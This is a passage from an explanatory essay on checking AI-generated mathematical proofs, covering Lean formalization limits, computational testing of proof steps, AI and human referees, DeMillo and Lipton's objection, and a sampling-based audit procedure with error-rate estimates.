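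The statement alone can take a lot of work to check. Axiom's version of the classification theorem relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement correctly expresses the theorem is that Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence that the statement is true, but Axiom could also have succeeded because a definition accidentally made the theorem easier.

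In some fields, such as symplectic geometry, Mathlib lacks the definitions needed even to state many theorems. Browning and colleagues considered 207 *Annals* papers. They rated 74 of them in the two hardest categories for formalizing the statement, and formalized none of those.

A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the files covered the main theorems. It withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof.

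Even a complete Lean proof of the right theorem doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the model doing the translation may have repaired or replaced part of the argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, though this doesn't stop a specialist from checking a particular statement. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true, but anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof still has to check that step.

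### Testing claims by computation

Most proofs don't have a formal version, but a short program can still test many of their claims. It should test the individual steps as well as the conclusion. Checking that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n up to a million doesn't expose the flaw in the proof, because the theorem is true. The flaw is in step 4, which claims that any number divisible by 4 and by 2 is divisible by 8, and a program that tests this claim finds a counterexample at 4.

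A failed test disproves the claim, since anyone can confirm that 4 isn't divisible by 8, but a passed test is much weaker evidence. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41². If a claim fails in 1% of cases, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing every failure (0.99¹⁰⁰), and 500 tests have a 0.7% chance. Random tests are unlikely to find failures that occur only in rare special cases. Many claims about infinite objects can't be tested this way.

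When a program checks a claim, its arithmetic doesn't depend on what a language model learned in training, but a language model often writes the program. If the model misinterprets the claim, the program may test the wrong thing, so a person should read the test as well as the result.

In the counterexample search that Gehrunger described in Proofs and Prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol tested each paper's main theorems. After a verification step, the study sorted the papers by the severity of what the search found.

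| Result | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Literal gap, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Almost two thirds of the earlier papers had a main theorem that was false as literally written, though most of these problems were small. The 1.5% in the last row represents only two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The search also can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples.

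### Human referees make different mistakes

A specialist can notice that a proof answers the wrong question, that a lemma contradicts a known example, or that the hard part is missing. Human referees are also the only check that works for every kind of proof, but they are slow and miss errors.

In seven of the 50 *Annals* papers, the models Browning and colleagues used found that the published theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Most of these omissions were trivial. For example, one theorem bounds a positive number above by a multiple of log ℓ, which is impossible when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0. Referees for one of the most selective journals in mathematics had either overlooked these cases or considered them too obvious to mention.

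Bianchi and colleagues built a GPT-5 checker that reported more mistakes in recent peer-reviewed AI papers than in older ones. At the NeurIPS conference, the average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Experts reviewed 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most were minor.

In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes checking a few dozen published papers with AI. The AI reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a former student had already noticed the same problem. The theorem in that paper still seems to hold, but the AI found counterexamples to theorems in other papers.

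Castillo-Ramirez stresses that checking a model's objection takes little time. For example, a mathematician can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for n = 2, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But neither this test nor the one by Bianchi and colleagues measured how many errors the models missed.

Logic Matters' *Proof-reading, with a bit of help from LLMs* shows how incomplete checks by language models can be. A logic book's author had Claude and Gemini check all of it. Both found nontrivial errors, but each missed some that the other caught. ChatGPT then found more in a couple of sample chapters.

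Human referees add the most when they work independently of the models. A referee who starts from a model's list of possible errors may look less carefully at everything else. Le Duc and Liberti warn that formal proofs can have a similar effect, because readers tend to trust anything labelled as formally certified.

### DeMillo and Lipton's objection

DeMillo and Lipton think that machine checking is based on a misunderstanding of what makes a proof valuable. In their view, a theorem becomes knowledge only when people read and criticize it. They have held this view since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued in *Social processes and proofs of theorems and programs* that formal verification of computer programs could never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. In 2026 DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, on three grounds they call Specification, Regress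 and Utility.

Specification is a problem, as the unfaithful Lean statements show. But a theorem's statement and definitions are usually far shorter than its proof, so Lean greatly reduces what people have to read. The file that states Axiom's theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 are definitions that a person has to check.

Any check can miss errors, including review by human referees, so each added check would itself need checking. An additional check is still worthwhile if it makes an undetected error less likely.

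The objection about utility is harder to answer, because a proof that nobody understands does little for mathematics beyond establishing a fact. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) reads the 1979 paper as making this point, not as claiming that mechanical checking fails. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, accepts results verified in Lean but calls doing so basically an appeal to authority in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

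One reply, which Idrissi (2026) makes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, is that knowing a theorem is true can be valuable in itself, though Idrissi agrees that the work isn't finished until people understand why it is true. Formalization can also contribute to that understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had lingering doubts about one of his proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant in navigating it.

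*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. Much of that process is now the Mathlib community's review of definitions and statements. For someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, a Lean proof of a carefully checked statement is stronger evidence than any number of favourable verdicts from language models.

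### Deciding what experts should read

Suppose three language models judge 1,000 proofs. They all pass 700, all fail 180, and disagree about 120. A small team of experts can settle the disagreements efficiently, because the judges' objections show them where to look. The team also needs to check some of the 700 proofs that passed unanimously, to find errors that all three judges missed.

A reasonable procedure is:

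1. Run the cheap checks on every proof. Test its claims by computation and look up the theorems it quotes.
2. If a proof has a formal version, have an expert read the formal statement and definitions, and check the list of assumptions.
3. For the remaining proofs, have experts examine specific objections, starting with those that would invalidate a main result.
4. Draw a random sample of the unanimous passes and have experts read those proofs in full, without telling them the verdicts.

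The sample has to be random. If experts choose the proofs that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they can't use the result to estimate how many remain elsewhere.

Suppose the experts read 100 of the 700 unanimous passes and find that six are flawed. The estimated error rate is 6%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the uncertainty:

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

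With p = 0.06, n = 100 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from roughly 3% to 12%. The 700 passes therefore contain about 42 flawed proofs, and plausibly anywhere from 20 to 85. Settling all 120 disagreements correctly would not have revealed any of them.

Reading four times as many proofs would halve the width of the interval. If 24 of 400 proofs were flawed, it would run from about 4% to 9%. Experts also miss errors, so the true rate is probably higher than the rate found in the audit. If they notice only four in five flawed proofs, the six they found imply a rate of 7.5%. A second expert should check each reported flaw, since the first may have mistaken a legitimate omission for an error.

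The audit takes a lot of time. Annotators needed two and a half hours per proof for competition solutions, and at that rate reading 100 proofs takes 250 hours. If checking an objection takes 15 minutes, settling 120 disagreements with one objection each takes 30 hours.

A team can focus the audit on riskier proofs if it weights the results correctly. Suppose 500 of the passes are in familiar subjects and 200 in a new one. The experts read 50 of each and find one flawed proof in the first group and five in the second, so the estimated error rates are 2% and 10%. The overall rate is then

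(500 × 2% + 200 × 10%) ÷ 700 = 4.3%

Dividing six by 100 would give 6%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents proofs from the new subject.

Reading 100 proofs removes only the six flawed ones found, so about 36 of the estimated 42 remain among the 600 unread proofs. If four of the six misapply the same theorem, the team can search the unread proofs for that theorem to find more flawed ones. The six also belong in the test set for choosing the next judge, because the current panel wrongly accepted them.

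Idrissi argues for continuing such audits even after a system has a good record, because it may perform differently after an update, in another subject or on a new selection of problems. A practical schedule is to audit a few passes every week, and a larger sample whenever the judge, the author model or the type of problem changes.
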